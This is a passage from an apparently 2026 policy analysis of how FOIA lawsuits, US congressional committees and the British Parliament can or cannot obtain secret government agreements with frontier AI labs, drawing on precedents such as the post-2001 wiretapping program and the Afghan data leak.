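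| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 27 emails and one Commerce letter telling labs which trusted partners officials had cleared | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government listed no GOLD EAGLE terms. Either it gave companies nothing in writing, or its search missed the documents. No court had ruled on the exemptions by early November, and there is no sign of a ruling since.

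One of the two lawsuits brought out part of a contract for AI on the military's classified networks, while the other failed to bring out even a voluntary procedure for reviewing commercial products. The type of document explains part of the difference. The Pentagon had a signed agreement with an outside company, while ONCD had a policy that officials wrote inside the White House, where the government can claim more privileges.

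### Do the grounds for withholding the framework hold up?

The government needs only one valid exemption for each passage it withholds, and its best argument is Exemption 1, which covers classified information. The government told Protect Democracy that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". That wording is close to the standard for Top Secret, the highest of the three classification levels in the 2009 executive order. Yet officials had gone through the framework with company staff on August 4.

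Fairly good evidence suggests that the framework was unclassified in August, including Trump's order and the White House official's remark to Axios that month about unclassified things. Semafor also reported that officials told companies they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework, which would be strange if it were Top Secret.

But this evidence may not be enough to win the case. The official was anonymous, spoke generally and did not expressly call the framework unclassified. Courts usually treat a secret as already public only if the government has officially disclosed the same information, and the remark revealed none of the framework's contents. The 2009 order allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it under FOIA, if a senior official takes part and reviews that document individually. So the framework could have been unclassified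 on August 4 and lawfully classified by October 30.

The remark could still make the judge less willing to rely on the government's word. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the appeals court above the one hearing this case, lets an agency win on sworn statements alone only if they are reasonably detailed and nothing in the record contradicts them. Protect Democracy can ask who classified the framework and when. If the answers are vague, the judge could read the seven pages.

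Showing the framework to companies does not cancel its classification either, provided their staff had clearances and officials controlled the copies. If the companies saw a version without the secret passages, that would help Protect Democracy by showing that officials can separate the secret parts from the rest.

The claim under Exemption 3 looks weaker. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which bars release of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that others share with the government, such as the technical signature of an attack or a method of blocking one. A procedure for reviewing commercial products does not obviously fit either term. The government's lawyers might argue that the review is a defensive measure, since that term includes procedures that reduce security risks. But the government wrote the framework itself, so they would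 still have to explain who shared it with the government.

Exemption 5 is the hardest exemption to justify for withholding the framework. The privilege for deliberations covers discussion before a decision, and the framework is the result of a decision. The privilege for legal advice normally ends when the client shows the advice to outsiders. In 2001 the Supreme Court also refused to treat documents as internal when the Interior Department had exchanged them with Native American tribes that were pursuing their own interests, and the labs have their own interests too.

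The privilege for presidential communications is broader, because it can protect final documents as well as drafts. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington, objecting to what she called governance by "secret law", ordered the release of a directive on foreign aid that President Obama had issued and officials had circulated widely. Her ruling does not bind other judges, but the argument for releasing an agreement with a company may be stronger, because Obama's directive had stayed within the government.

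The government also told Protect Democracy that it could not separate any releasable passage from the 60 pages. This is hard to believe of the framework, since some of it presumably repeats the public June order. The claim is also routine. The U.S. government (2026) cited the same three exemptions and made the same claim in a brief defending its refusal to release a different memorandum.

Protect Democracy has a reasonable chance of getting part of the framework, but it is less likely to get all of it, because the government can probably justify withholding any passage that reveals how the classified test works.

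The case for withholding the other records is mixed. The draft order is a typical Exemption 5 document because it predates the decision and includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. But the government offered this draft as its record of the legal authority for both programs, and the four offices apparently found no finished legal opinion. One could still exist at the Justice Department, which Protect Democracy did not sue.

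The 28 messages about trusted partners contain customer names that labs gave the government in confidence, which the government can easily withhold under *Argus Leader*. But the government itself decides whether to clear a customer, just as the Federal Reserve itself decided to make its loans. A judge might therefore order officials to release the dates of the approvals, the labs concerned and any stated reasons, with the customers' names blacked out. The government should also have to explain how it sent messages it calls classified, because officials may not send classified information by ordinary email. The claim could be true, since some labs have access to secure networks.

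### What the law cannot reach

FOIA covers written and recorded information, so a phone call between an official and a lab leaves nothing to release unless somebody takes notes. This seriously weakens oversight, because officials have dealt with labs informally on important matters. Anthropic said it received only verbal evidence of the flaw that led the government to restrict Fable 5. *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) describes a similar problem with officials' own use of AI.

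FOIA also doesn't cover the president's closest advisers. Within the White House, it applies only to offices with substantial authority of their own. ONCD and the science office have FOIA rules and, according to Protect Democracy, count as agencies, but an appeals court ruled in 1996 that the National Security Council is not one. The public can't request a president's own records until five years after the administration ends, which for Trump's current term means 2034.

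The Super Intelligence Force, which oversees the Accord, may also fall outside the Freedom of Information Act. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit held that a Reagan-era task force of senior officials was not an agency under the Act, even though most of its members ran agencies. Requesters would probably do better to ask the FTC, whose chairman helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, for the records it keeps.

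Company files are also out of reach unless the government has obtained them. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that research data in a private group's possession were not agency records, even though federal grants had paid for the research. If an auditor hired under the Accord reports only to a lab's directors, the public can't use these requests to get the auditor's findings. Nor can it get a lab's own logs of how the military uses its model. The labs may not be free to speak either, since the review framework was expected to include nondisclosure requirements, according to Axios.

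Finally, an agency can refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if the answer would itself reveal a secret. A requester who correctly suspected a covert contract with a lab could get that reply and still not know whether the contract exists.

### FOIA against the five tests

FOIA works best for obtaining the terms of signed contracts at ordinary agencies. It has revealed much less about the government's reasons or what happens under a deal. The Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) announced a suit over the last of these. The fund is suing on behalf of The War Horse, a nonprofit news outlet, after the Pentagon refused to disclose how senior military officials use generative AI.

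Even a complete refusal can be informative, though. While explaining why it would release nothing, the government disclosed the framework's title, length and date, and that officials had sent labs a series of messages clearing particular customers. The public knew none of this before Protect Democracy sued.

FOIA's worst failure is delay. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted thirteen days, less than the twenty working days an agency normally has to reply. Protect Democracy waited 84 days, even with a focused request, lawyers and a lawsuit. OpenAI's February amendment appeared in The Intercept in September, after the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to OpenAI and other companies. FOIA is therefore mainly useful for agreements that stay in force for years.

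People who file FOIA requests don't need expertise, because any specialist can examine a document once it is public. Khlaaf, the former OpenAI engineer, could criticize the labs' risk forecasts because The Intercept had obtained the clause requiring those forecasts. In court, however, the judge deciding what to release may know little about AI and has to rely heavily on officials to explain the danger of disclosure.

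FOIA's main strength is that it informs the public. A requester can publish everything the government releases, while a member of Congress who reads a classified contract usually can't disclose its contents. British information law has the same advantage.

A judge in a FOIA case can order the government to release a document but cannot change the agreement itself, so any change has to come from public pressure. That pressure sometimes works. OpenAI tightened its surveillance clause within days of publishing it, after a backlash. But OpenAI chose to publish soon after signing, while FOIA requests usually bring out a contract after both sides have been working under it for months.

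## What can Congress and its intelligence committees see?

Some members of Congress can see secret contracts without a FOIA lawsuit, by reading classified documents in secure rooms at the Capitol. Committees can also order officials to testify. What a member can read depends largely on which committees they sit on.

### The duty to inform the intelligence committees

The House and the Senate each have a committee that oversees the intelligence agencies, largely behind closed doors. Congress set them up in the 1970s after investigators found that the agencies had spied on Americans. Title V of the National Security Act governs what the executive branch must tell them:

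- **Ordinary intelligence activities.** The president must ensure that both committees are "fully and currently informed", including about significant activities that an agency plans but has not begun. Agency heads must also answer the committees' requests for information, including the legal basis for an activity. They may take "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, which gives them some room to hold details back.
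- **Covert action.** This means a secret attempt to influence events abroad without the United States acknowledging its role. The president must approve it in writing and normally tell both committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight people, namely the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee.

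The act sets no penalty for failing to inform the committees. They have to rely on their power over budgets, nominations and subpoenas.

Much of the intelligence committees' work on budgets is secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives the public one large figure, the $81.9 billion that the administration requested for the National Intelligence Program. The details are in a classified annex, which the committee shares with the appropriations committees and the president. The committee's rules allow any senator to read it.

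Committee members who read the annex are not guaranteed a debate about it. Senator Ron Wyden filed two amendments to this year's annex five days before the committee met in May. The chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that they had missed the deadline, and the committee upheld his ruling 9 to 8 along party lines. Wyden wrote that he could not recall the committee refusing to consider such an amendment in his more than 25 years as a member. He and Senator Martin Heinrich voted against the bill partly because of secret activities covered by the annex, but the public does not know whether those activities involve AI.

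### Other committees and auditors

The armed services committees set policy for the Pentagon through the annual defense bill. The appropriations committees decide how much agencies can spend on both military and intelligence work. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a single bill with nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress and publishes most of its reports. The law normally requires prototype agreements worth more than $5 million, such as the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the labs, to include a clause that lets GAO examine the company's records. GAO has had more trouble with intelligence agencies, which have long disputed its authority, but the committees can direct it to review them. The Senate report, for example, orders a GAO audit of intelligence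 support for vetting student visas.

Inspectors general investigate from inside an agency and report to both its head and Congress. They can see a great deal, but the president can remove them, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. Christopher Fox, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, has argued that his office needs law-enforcement powers to do its job, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The House's intelligence bill would grant those powers.

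### Which committee covers which deal?

No committee is responsible for agreements with AI labs as such. The table follows the committees' usual jurisdictions.

| Deal | Committees with the strongest claim | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts for classified networks | Armed services; defense appropriators | The intelligence committees have a clear claim only when an intelligence agency uses the model |
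| The classified hacking test | Intelligence; armed services, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon | The Treasury and the civilian cyber agency share the work and answer to other committees |
| The model-review framework | Senate Homeland Security and House Oversight, for the White House cyber office | No committee oversees all the agencies involved |
| Export-control letters | Senate Banking; House Foreign Affairs | Members may see information that they cannot publish |
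| CAISI's testing agreements | Senate Commerce; House Science | CAISI staff now also report to the White House |
| The Accord and its task force | Commerce committees, for the FTC; intelligence, for the director of national intelligence | The promises themselves are private conduct |

The classified test is the clearest case for oversight by the intelligence committees. The NSA's role is also growing. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part in the review. The committees could ask for the companies' names.

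Even here, officials could dispute whether testing an American company's product is an "intelligence activity". Title V says the term includes covert action and financial intelligence but doesn't otherwise define it. Officials could describe the test as cybersecurity work. The committees have a stronger argument that it is an intelligence activity, because an intelligence agency runs it, the results are classified, and it measures an ability the NSA uses against foreign targets.

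The intelligence committees have a much weaker case for seeing the framework, because a White House office that is not an intelligence agency wrote it. Their case is weakest for a lab's promise under the Accord, because the company is the one acting. They could still question the director of national intelligence, who helps lead the task force.

The Senate's bill could add to the uncertainty, because Section 609 would limit the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Cotton and four other Republicans said they want to stop agencies from drifting into domestic matters, which is a reasonable aim. But an official could cite the section to avoid briefing the committees about tests of American models, even though it does not mention the duty to inform Congress.

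Responsibility for a deal can also shift after it is signed. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so the committees that oversee Commerce should be able to follow its work. But in November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the center, whose longer new name includes "Super Intelligence", had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A Commerce official who testifies about the center may no longer know who is directing it.

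Oversight can also suffer when military and intelligence programs are split between committees. The Senate Intelligence Committee complains in its report that barriers between the two kinds of secret program "impede oversight". It was writing about space, but the same could happen with AI. If a combatant command and the Defense Intelligence Agency both use ChatGPT to pick out targets, the armed services committees would oversee one use and the intelligence committees the other, even though both might fall under the same contract.

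### The wiretapping program after 2001

The warrantless wiretapping program is the closest precedent, because it was also a secret arrangement that depended on private technology companies. In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries when it suspected a link to terrorism, without the court orders that the law required. The agency also collected phone and internet records in bulk.

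Telephone companies carried the traffic, so the NSA needed their help. According to a 2007 report by the Senate Intelligence Committee, the government regularly sent the companies letters saying the president had authorized the work. All but one of the letters also said the attorney general had found it lawful.

The White House began briefing the senior members of the two intelligence committees about the program on October 25, 2001. Inspectors general later counted 17 briefings for lawmakers before the program became public in December 2005. For most of that time, only a few lawmakers knew about it, and they could not discuss it with colleagues or staff.

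One of them was Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee. After a briefing on July 17, 2003, he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney. He said that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, because he could not consult staff or a lawyer, he could not fully evaluate the program, much less endorse it. He put a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices, and the public did not learn of his doubts for more than two years.

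When Rockefeller released the letter, the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, said that senators have significant tools for influencing the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have pressed for a briefing of the whole committee or tried to cut the program's money in the annex. But Rockefeller would have had to explain his reasons to colleagues who were not allowed to know about the program.

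The White House probably had no right to limit the briefings this way. The act allows briefings of only eight leaders for covert action, which it defines to exclude activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. In January 2006, after the limited briefings had gone on for four years, the Congressional Research Service concluded that they appeared inconsistent with the law.

The briefings also let the administration claim congressional support. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify part of the program as lawful, and the White House called in the congressional leaders. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales later testified that they had agreed the program should continue, but several Democrats who attended denied it.

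*The New York Times* exposed the wiretapping on December 16, 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. One of its sources was Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer. Customers then filed dozens of lawsuits against the phone companies, giving courts a chance to rule on the program.

Congress ended those lawsuits with a law it passed in July 2008, which required judges to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that the company had received one of the government's written assurances. Supporters argued that companies had acted in good faith during an emergency and might refuse to help next time. Rockefeller, who by then chaired the committee, was among the bill's leading backers. The same law ordered the inspectors general to investigate the program, and they published a report in July 2009, nearly eight years after the program began.

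Rockefeller had access and, at least at first, plenty of time, but he lacked expert help and the freedom to speak, so his access did almost nothing to restrain the program. His silence even helped officials, who could say that Congress had known. The AI deals are less secret. The public knows that most of them exist, so senators on the intelligence committee can ask about them openly, as several did in 2026.

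### What lawmakers asked in 2026

Most, but not all, of the pressure came from Democrats. On June 18, the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) challenged the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic as a significant new use of export controls. Eight days later, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican on the intelligence committee, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing its research where possible. His committee has some of the best access in Congress, but he was relying on a newspaper. His letter, posted by the Office of Senator Budd (2026), begins by referring to "reports" that CAISI had been told to stop, and cites *The Wall Street Journal* in a footnote.

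On August 3, five Democratic senators sent nine questions to six senior officials, which the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) published. They asked what standards officials use to restrict a model, under which laws, who decides, and how a company can appeal. They also asked how officials keep records of informal requests for a lab to change a model. The senators requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

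Three of the five senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Mark Kelly and Mark Warner, sit on the intelligence committee, and Warner is its vice chair. If the reviews count as an intelligence activity, officials already had to explain their legal basis to that committee on request. Either officials had not explained it, or the senators wanted an answer they could repeat in public.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked about lobbying in an October letter. Gold (2026) first reported the letter in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, and 李 describes it most fully in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*. Citing press reports, the senators wrote that a May draft had required a 60-day government evaluation and then 75 days of testing with a limited group of users, and had let the government block a model with unacceptable risks. They said officials made the scheme voluntary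 after executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. The senators asked for the drafts, records of meetings, and the companies' answers to a 31-question survey from the White House cyber office, all by October 19.

Republicans mostly asked for more organized cooperation with the labs. *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reported that Senator Todd Young, who is also on the intelligence committee, wanted formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers. Senator Josh Hawley welcomed the administration's informal testing but told Roll Call he wanted "a little more process around it" (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Their party's leaders were less interested, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves.

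No substantive reply to any of these letters appears to be public. Officials may have answered some privately, but on October 30 the administration was still withholding every page of the framework from Protect Democracy. Warren's July request for the full text of the Pentagon contracts did not produce a public copy either.

One reason is that a letter from a senator in the minority has little legal force. In a 2017 opinion, the Justice Department argued that individual members cannot conduct oversight without authorization from their chamber or a committee. As the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, Warren may have a stronger right to information that Commerce gathers under the export-control law, which guarantees access to the senior minority member as well as the chairman. But she could not publish it unless the full committee decided that keeping it secret was against the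 national interest.

### What the annual bills would require

Congress often passes the intelligence bill as part of the defense bill. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* shows that it did so last year. Congress had not finished this year's defense bill by early December 2026.

The Senate's intelligence bill has eleven sections on AI. None of them requires an agency to give Congress its contract with a lab or to report how a model review turned out, although the classified annex might. In the text of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), these come closest:

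- **New uses of AI (Section 705).** Every 180 days, the director of national intelligence would describe new uses that agencies are considering for the coming year, with their risks, testing and costs. The reports would have to be classified.
- **Targeting (Section 702).** The director would review how agencies use AI to help choose lethal targets and name the tools involved. This report would be unclassified, with a classified annex if needed.
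- **Sharing intelligence with labs (Section 701).** The NSA would run a three-year pilot program with AI companies that serve the military or the intelligence agencies. It would have to send the committees only one report, shortly before the program ends. Anything a company shared under the program would be exempt from FOIA.

Senator Kelly's office credits him with the first two in *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*. They would give the committees considerable information about what happens under a deal but would not cover the military's own use of AI, where the Pentagon's largest known deals are. The pilot program would also create a new ground for refusing requests like Protect Democracy's.

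The House's intelligence bill would "significantly" increase spending on frontier models, according to the House Intelligence Committee (2026), and would forbid agencies from hiding financial information from the intelligence committees. Federal News Network reports that the unclassified text gives no figure for AI, and that only one intelligence agency has ever received a clean audit. If the committees cannot get full accounts for an agency, they will struggle to find a single AI contract.

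The House passed its defense bill in July, 216 to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate's version would require the Pentagon to forecast its demand for AI and brief Congress each year from September 2027, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Last year's compromise bill ordered the department to set up a committee on the military implications of human-level AI (DefenseScoop, 2025, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*). Neither requirement would show Congress the terms the Pentagon has accepted from a lab.

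### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January. Their senior members will then chair the committees, which will let them call hearings, set the agenda and usually issue subpoenas. The members who wrote unanswered letters in 2026 will be able to demand documents. Democrats on the intelligence committee could also hold the debate on the annex that Wyden lost by one vote.

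Congress may not get much quickly by subpoenaing the government. The House subpoenaed former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019, but a legal fight delayed his closed-door interview until June 2021. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute officials who defy Congress, and Trump can veto any new law.

Congress may find it easier to get information from the labs, which cannot claim executive privilege themselves and depend on public trust. But in the wiretapping case, three phone companies told a House committee in October 2007 that they could not discuss their part in the program because the government had declared it a state secret. Labs with classified contracts could say much the same, but they could not use that excuse for an unclassified promise such as the Accord.

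### How well does committee oversight work?

The best-known criticism comes from the 9/11 Commission, which in 2004 called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". It recommended either a single joint committee or one committee in each chamber with control over both policy and money, but Congress adopted neither.

Political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that lawmakers rarely search agencies for problems. Instead, they wait for citizens and interest groups to complain, which takes less effort and wins more votes. This works badly for secret programs because the people who might complain do not know about them. Amy Zegart applied similar reasoning to intelligence oversight in *Eyes on Spies* (2011). She found that voters seldom reward the work, that members have little time to build expertise, and that giving separate committees control of policy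 and funding weakens the intelligence committees.

The AI deals partly fit this theory. Companies that officials shut out of the review have a strong reason to complain, and so does a lab that loses a contract. Anthropic complained publicly. Labs satisfied with a secret deal won't complain, and people whose data a model analyzes usually can't.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's investigation of CIA torture is the strongest evidence that committees can do better. Committee staff reviewed more than six million pages over several years and concluded that the agency had misled Congress about how brutal its interrogations were and how well they worked. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014. But the investigation began after journalists had exposed the program, most of the Republicans withdrew from it, and the full report is still classified.

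### Congress against the five tests

Congress's great advantage is that its intelligence committees can see parts of a deal that a judge in a FOIA case would probably let the government withhold, including what an agency does with a model. Their access to White House rules and informal requests is much less certain, and the minority party often has to ask the press.

Congress could also act in time, since the law covers activities that agencies have not yet begun. In 2026, though, it mostly learned of the government's interventions from the companies and the press. Five senators gave the administration 30 days to reply, which was longer than the 18 days for which Commerce restricted Anthropic's models.

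The committees have cleared staff, but few of them can test a frontier model. The committees could borrow people who can from GAO or the agencies, though agency staff would then be judging their own agencies' work. Members also need permission to use the staff they have, as Rockefeller's letter shows.

Congress is weakest at informing the public. Under Senate rules, the intelligence committee can vote to release classified information, and if the president objects, the full Senate decides. The House committee used a similar rule in 2018 to publish a memo criticizing FBI surveillance, but Trump had approved its release. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say on the floor, but their chamber can punish them and officials may stop briefing them.

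Congress has more power than any other overseer to change the outcome. It can refuse to pay for a contract, ban a use of AI or require the government to publish its review rules. It has used none of these powers on a lab deal so far, and after the wiretapping scandal it used its power to protect the companies involved. The new majority will have more reason to act, but it will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

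## What can the British Parliament see?

Members of the British Parliament have weaker rights to secret papers than members of Congress do, but their government has published more of its agreements with AI labs. It has published its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in full, whereas the texts of CAISI's agreements in the United States are unpublished. However, the British memoranda contain few firm promises. The terms on which government scientists test new models matter more, and those are secret in both countries.

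### What the government has agreed with the labs

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed all three memoranda in 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) came first, in February, and mostly concerns using AI to help people find government information and services online. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July and is broader. It lists justice, education, and "defence and security" as possible areas for working together, and it suggests a new program for sharing technical information with government testers.

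The December agreement with Google, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), is the most specific. It gives the testers "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models for 36 months. The memorandum also states that it creates no financial commitments and gives Google no advantage in bidding for later contracts.

All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. The government must present a treaty to Parliament before ratifying it, but it does not need Parliament's approval for an agreement with a company.

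Projects have followed anyway. Anthropic announced that DSIT had chosen it to help build an AI assistant for the government's website, and described the work as building on its memorandum. In March 2026 an MP asked whether the government had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with the three labs. The AI minister's answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), mentioned the assistant and a project with the Ministry of Justice but named no deliverables. It referred the MP to the published texts, which contain none either.

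The testers work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in November 2023. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models in voluntary collaboration with their developers, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025). The government has not published the terms, so outsiders don't know how early a lab must hand over a model, how long the testers keep it, or whether the lab can object to a published result. On the same day as the government's memorandum, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a "new Memorandum of Understanding" on safety research between Google DeepMind and AISI. This may refer to the security section of the government's memorandum, or to another text that the public has not seen.

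In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on such access because of commercial and security sensitivities. Five months later, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister volunteered to the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organizations with early access to Mythos and Fable. One explanation is that officials confirm access only after a lab has announced it. If so, the labs are deciding what Parliament may know. A less charitable explanation is that the government sets aside these sensitivities when the answer makes it look good.

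The Ministry of Defence seems to buy frontier AI mostly as part of larger products. In September 2025 it announced a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for a secure system cut off from the internet. At the end of the year it gave Palantir a contract of about £240 million without an open competition. Palantir's Maven platform runs the labs' models for the Pentagon. The published notice for the British contract describes data analysis to support military decisions at several levels of secrecy. A reader cannot tell from it whether a frontier model is involved, let alone whether the ministry accepted a lab's usage policy or insisted on a term such as "any lawful use".

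| Agreement | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Memoranda with labs | The full text | Anything the two sides have agreed since |
| AISI's testing terms | That testing is voluntary, and some results | The terms, and a full list of the models tested |
| Defence Ministry contracts | Supplier, value and general purpose | The models involved, permitted uses and safeguards |

### Which committees could ask for more

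The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) is the closest British equivalent of the congressional intelligence committees. Its nine members come from both Houses of Parliament and can see highly classified material about MI5, MI6, GCHQ (Britain's counterpart to the NSA) and military intelligence. The prime minister nominates the members and receives each report before Parliament does. After consulting the committee, the prime minister can cut passages that would harm the agencies' work, but the published report must show that cuts were made.

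The Prime Minister also controls when the committee's reports are published. Boris Johnson received its report on Russia in October 2019, but the public could not read it until July 2020, partly because of an election.

AISI is a civilian body and seems to fall outside the ISC's remit. But Narayan has told MPs that AISI shares what it learns with the intelligence agencies and with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The ISC could therefore ask what the agencies do with the results and which models they use themselves.

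The Defence Committee is the obvious body to examine the Google and Palantir contracts. As a House of Commons committee, it has the formal power to "send for persons, papers and records", but in practice it cannot force ministers to hand over secret documents. Under government guidance, officials should withhold sensitive material unless ministers agree to share it, usually in private.

The full House of Commons can do more by passing a motion called a humble address, which ministers treat as an order to produce papers. MPs used one in February 2026 to demand documents about Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington, and the government agreed to send the sensitive ones to the ISC. MPs could try to get AISI's testing terms the same way. But a government with a majority can normally defeat such a motion, so it usually passes only if some of the government's own MPs rebel.

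The National Audit Office (NAO) has a statutory right to see departments' records, and the Public Accounts Committee questions officials about what the NAO finds. Both examine public spending, so they are well suited to scrutinizing the defence contracts but badly suited to scrutinizing the memoranda, which commit no money. The committee's recent work on AI has been about government buying in general. Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) shows that DSIT's top official reported back to the committee in May on matters such as a purchasing system with 598 suppliers.

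Other committees question ministers about policy. When DSIT signed the memoranda, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was responsible for scrutinizing the department. Responsibility for AI has since moved, and by September 2026 the AI minister worked in both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Business and Trade Committee expanded its name to match the new department's and has done most of the recent committee work on AI safety.

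### The Afghan data leak

None of these powers helps a committee that does not know there is anything to ask about, as happened with the Afghan data leak.

In February 2022 a member of the British military emailed someone outside the government a spreadsheet with the details of 18,714 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. He thought it listed about 150 people. Many of the Afghans had applied because they had worked with British forces and feared the Taliban. The Ministry of Defence discovered the leak only on August 14, 2023, after somebody posted part of the list on Facebook. Journalists found out at about the same time.

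The ministry went to court, and on September 1, 2023 a High Court judge granted a "superinjunction", which barred everyone who knew of it from revealing the leak or the order. No British government had obtained one before. The order was meant to avoid prompting the Taliban, who might not yet have had the list, to look for it. In April 2024 ministers secretly created a route to bring some of the people on the list to Britain. The ministry later estimated that this would cost about £850 million.

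In May 2024 another judge, Martin Chamberlain, decided to lift the order, but the Court of Appeal overruled him that July. Early in 2025 the new defence secretary, John Healey, commissioned a review by a retired official, Paul Rimmer. Rimmer found that the Taliban probably already had the information and that being on the list was unlikely by itself to make someone a target. Chamberlain lifted the order on July 15, 2025, after 683 days. He wrote that it had created a "scrutiny vacuum".

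Few people in Parliament knew before then. The ministry told the Speaker of the House of Commons, who could not discuss it either. A minister briefed Healey, then the opposition's defence spokesman, on December 12, 2023, and served him with the order at the meeting. The Defence Committee and the ISC learned of the leak when the public did. The ISC's chair, Lord Beamish, immediately demanded the intelligence assessments behind the order. He pointed out that, by law, classification is no reason to withhold material from his committee.

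In November 2025 the Public Accounts Committee concluded that the ministry had also not properly informed the head of the NAO, who audits its accounts. Because the ministry had not recorded the cost of the secret response separately, the NAO could not confirm the £850 million figure.

The government had a good reason for secrecy at first, because the danger to the Afghans was real. But that doesn't explain why it didn't tell the ISC, which exists to hear such things in private. If an outsider had been able to request a review like Rimmer's in 2023, the secrecy might have ended much sooner.

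Such an order is unlikely in an AI deal, because the companies can usually stay quiet. But a committee could still be unaware of the deal. If GCHQ signed a covert agreement with a lab, the ISC would have the right to see it but might not know it existed. American law at least requires the president to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed without being asked.

### Freedom-of-information requests

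Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask a public body for records and should get an answer within twenty working days. The body can take longer if it needs to weigh the public interest. DSIT and the Ministry of Defence are covered, but the intelligence agencies are not. Five exemptions are likely to come up in requests about AI deals:

- **Security bodies (section 23).** This covers anything that came from the intelligence agencies or relates to them. It is absolute, so officials need not consider the public interest. Some of AISI's correspondence probably falls under it.
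- **National security (section 24).** Officials can withhold other information if secrecy is needed to protect national security and the public interest favors it.
- **Policy formulation (section 35).** This protects the making of government policy, again subject to the public interest.
- **Information given in confidence (section 41).** This protects what a company tells the government in confidence.
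- **Commercial interests (section 43).** Officials must show that release would harm, or would be likely to harm, somebody's business, and then weigh the public interest.

Section 43 is better for requesters than its American counterpart, which since the *Argus Leader* ruling mostly requires a company to show that it keeps the information private. Section 41 covers only information that an authority "obtained" from someone else. In 2006 a tribunal considering a request for the terms on which the airline Ryanair used Derry's city-owned airport held that a concluded agreement generally doesn't qualify, because both sides made it. By this reasoning, AISI could keep a lab's technical documents confidential under section 41 but not the terms of access.

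A requester whose request is refused can ask for an internal review and then complain to the Information Commissioner free of charge. The commissioner can read the withheld records and order their release, and either side can appeal to a tribunal. In the United States, Protect Democracy had to sue to get this kind of outside review. Ministers can veto a disclosure order in some cases, but they have rarely done so.

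No decision by the commissioner on a memorandum or testing agreement with a frontier lab appears to be public. Requests about other technology companies have had mixed results. In June 2020 the government released its contracts with Palantir, Google and others for a health-data project, after the news site openDemocracy and the campaign group Foxglove threatened to sue. When the health service published a later contract with Palantir in 2023, it blacked out 417 of the 586 pages. In March 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* used the act to get the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, the minister who had signed the memorandum with Anthropic a month earlier. The release was novel, but it showed only how he used AI and revealed nothing about the government's agreements with the companies.

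### What committees said, and what ministers replied

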